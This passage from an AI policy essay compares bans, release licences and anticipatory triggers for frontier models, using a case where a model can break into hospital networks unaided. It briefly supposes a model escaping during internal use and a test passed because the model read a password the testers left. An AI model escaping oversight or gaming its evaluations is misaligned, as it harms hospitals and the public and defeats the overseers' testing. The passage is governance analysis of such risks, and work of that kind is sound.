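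Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a similar suspicion in September, in response to Amodei's first essay on pacing. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a general slowdown might have helped it stay ahead. Sacks uses this complaint to argue for narrower rules. Karpf, however, supports regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and wants somebody else to write the rules.

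Parts of the plan fit poorly with the capture theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. The speed limit would also bind the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. That fits the idea that the plan suits Anthropic, but share prices move for many reasons.

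The threshold, the cost of compliance and the choice of evaluators would be more informative than anyone's motives. If Anthropic drafted those details and Congress copied them, the charge would be hard to answer.

### Microsoft's mandatory tests

Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release, and to make those tests compulsory. Developers could still train a model and use it internally without approval, but could not lawfully release it untested.

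A compulsory test amounts to a licence only if the government can block the release of a model that does badly. Without that power, the government gains only information. Microsoft goes further and wants results to inform decisions about "what may proceed" and under what safeguards. This comes close to a release licence for the few most advanced models, but it would not affect most developers.

Microsoft also wants governments to accept one another's tests where the methods are equivalent. If three governments each needed 20 working days and tested in turn, a developer would wait 12 weeks, compared with four under mutual recognition. But a mistake by one government's testers would then affect the others too, so an agreement might still require a second team to check the most serious risks.

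### A dangerous ability two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, its testers find that the model can break into a common type of hospital network without human help.

If the law bans models with this ability, the developer cannot launch the model unless it removes the ability and shows that it is gone. The ban protects hospitals from this model, but stops their software suppliers from using it to find and repair the weakness. Another developer may release a similar model abroad a few months later.

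Under a licensing regime, the developer would have applied for a licence well before setting a launch date. It now has to tell the authority what it has found. The authority can refuse, ask for more tests, or approve the model on condition that it does not answer certain requests. Hospital suppliers get early access only if the licence allows a limited release. If the authority approved the model before anyone found the problem, it needs the power to suspend the licence within days.

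Under anticipatory governance, the result depends on what officials and legislators prepared beforehand. A good system would have a trigger that postpones the launch automatically. Government testers would confirm the finding, and the developer would give hospital suppliers access to the model first, then release it to the public once the suppliers had distributed a patch. Without a trigger, the developer alone decides whether to go ahead, perhaps in the same week a competitor plans to launch. California's SB 53 would hold the developer to its own published framework, which would stop the launch only if the framework was strict enough.

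Small changes to the case can make a different design look best.

| | Ban on the ability | Licence to release | Anticipatory designs with a binding trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is false | The developer has to show that the ability is absent | The model waits until the authority is satisfied | A short delay while a second team repeats the test |
| The model is only for internal use | Unlawful, if anyone finds out | Does not apply | Depends on reports, embedded evaluators and limits on internal use |
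| The developer plans to publish the weights | No release | No release until approval | No release until the trigger's conditions are met |
| The weights are already public | Hard to enforce against people with copies | Too late | Warnings and repairs |

A test could raise a false alarm if the testers had left a password in a file and the model simply read it. A second team could discover this in a few days, but the harm from the mistake depends on how long the model is held back. If half of all alarms are false, a government that imposes a 14-day delay after each one will cause one needless two-week delay for every dangerous model it catches. With 90-day suspensions, each needless delay would last three months. Under a ban or a licence, the developer also has to persuade officials that the model lacks a dangerous capability, which can take longer than showing that it has one.

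If the developer does not plan to release the model, the planned launch on the 15th might be the day its own engineers start using it. A licence required only for release would give the government no role. California's quarterly summary might reach officials up to three months later, by which time the time horizon of the best models could have almost doubled. Embedded evaluators could learn about the problem the same week, but they could not stop the engineers. Amodei's speed limit would keep the model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days, but it would not by itself stop the company from using the model for other work, during which it could still escape.

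The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models before they are published. A developer can't recall published weights, so a wrong approval is permanent, while a wrong refusal only makes users wait. An authority that can refuse publication is therefore worth more than one that can only react. After publication, a licence is of little use. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and a file that anyone can copy has none. A developer in another country might also publish a model with the same ability without US approval. If that model could exploit a weakness in hospital software, the hospitals' security would depend on whether their suppliers had already found the weakness and whether anyone had installed the patch.
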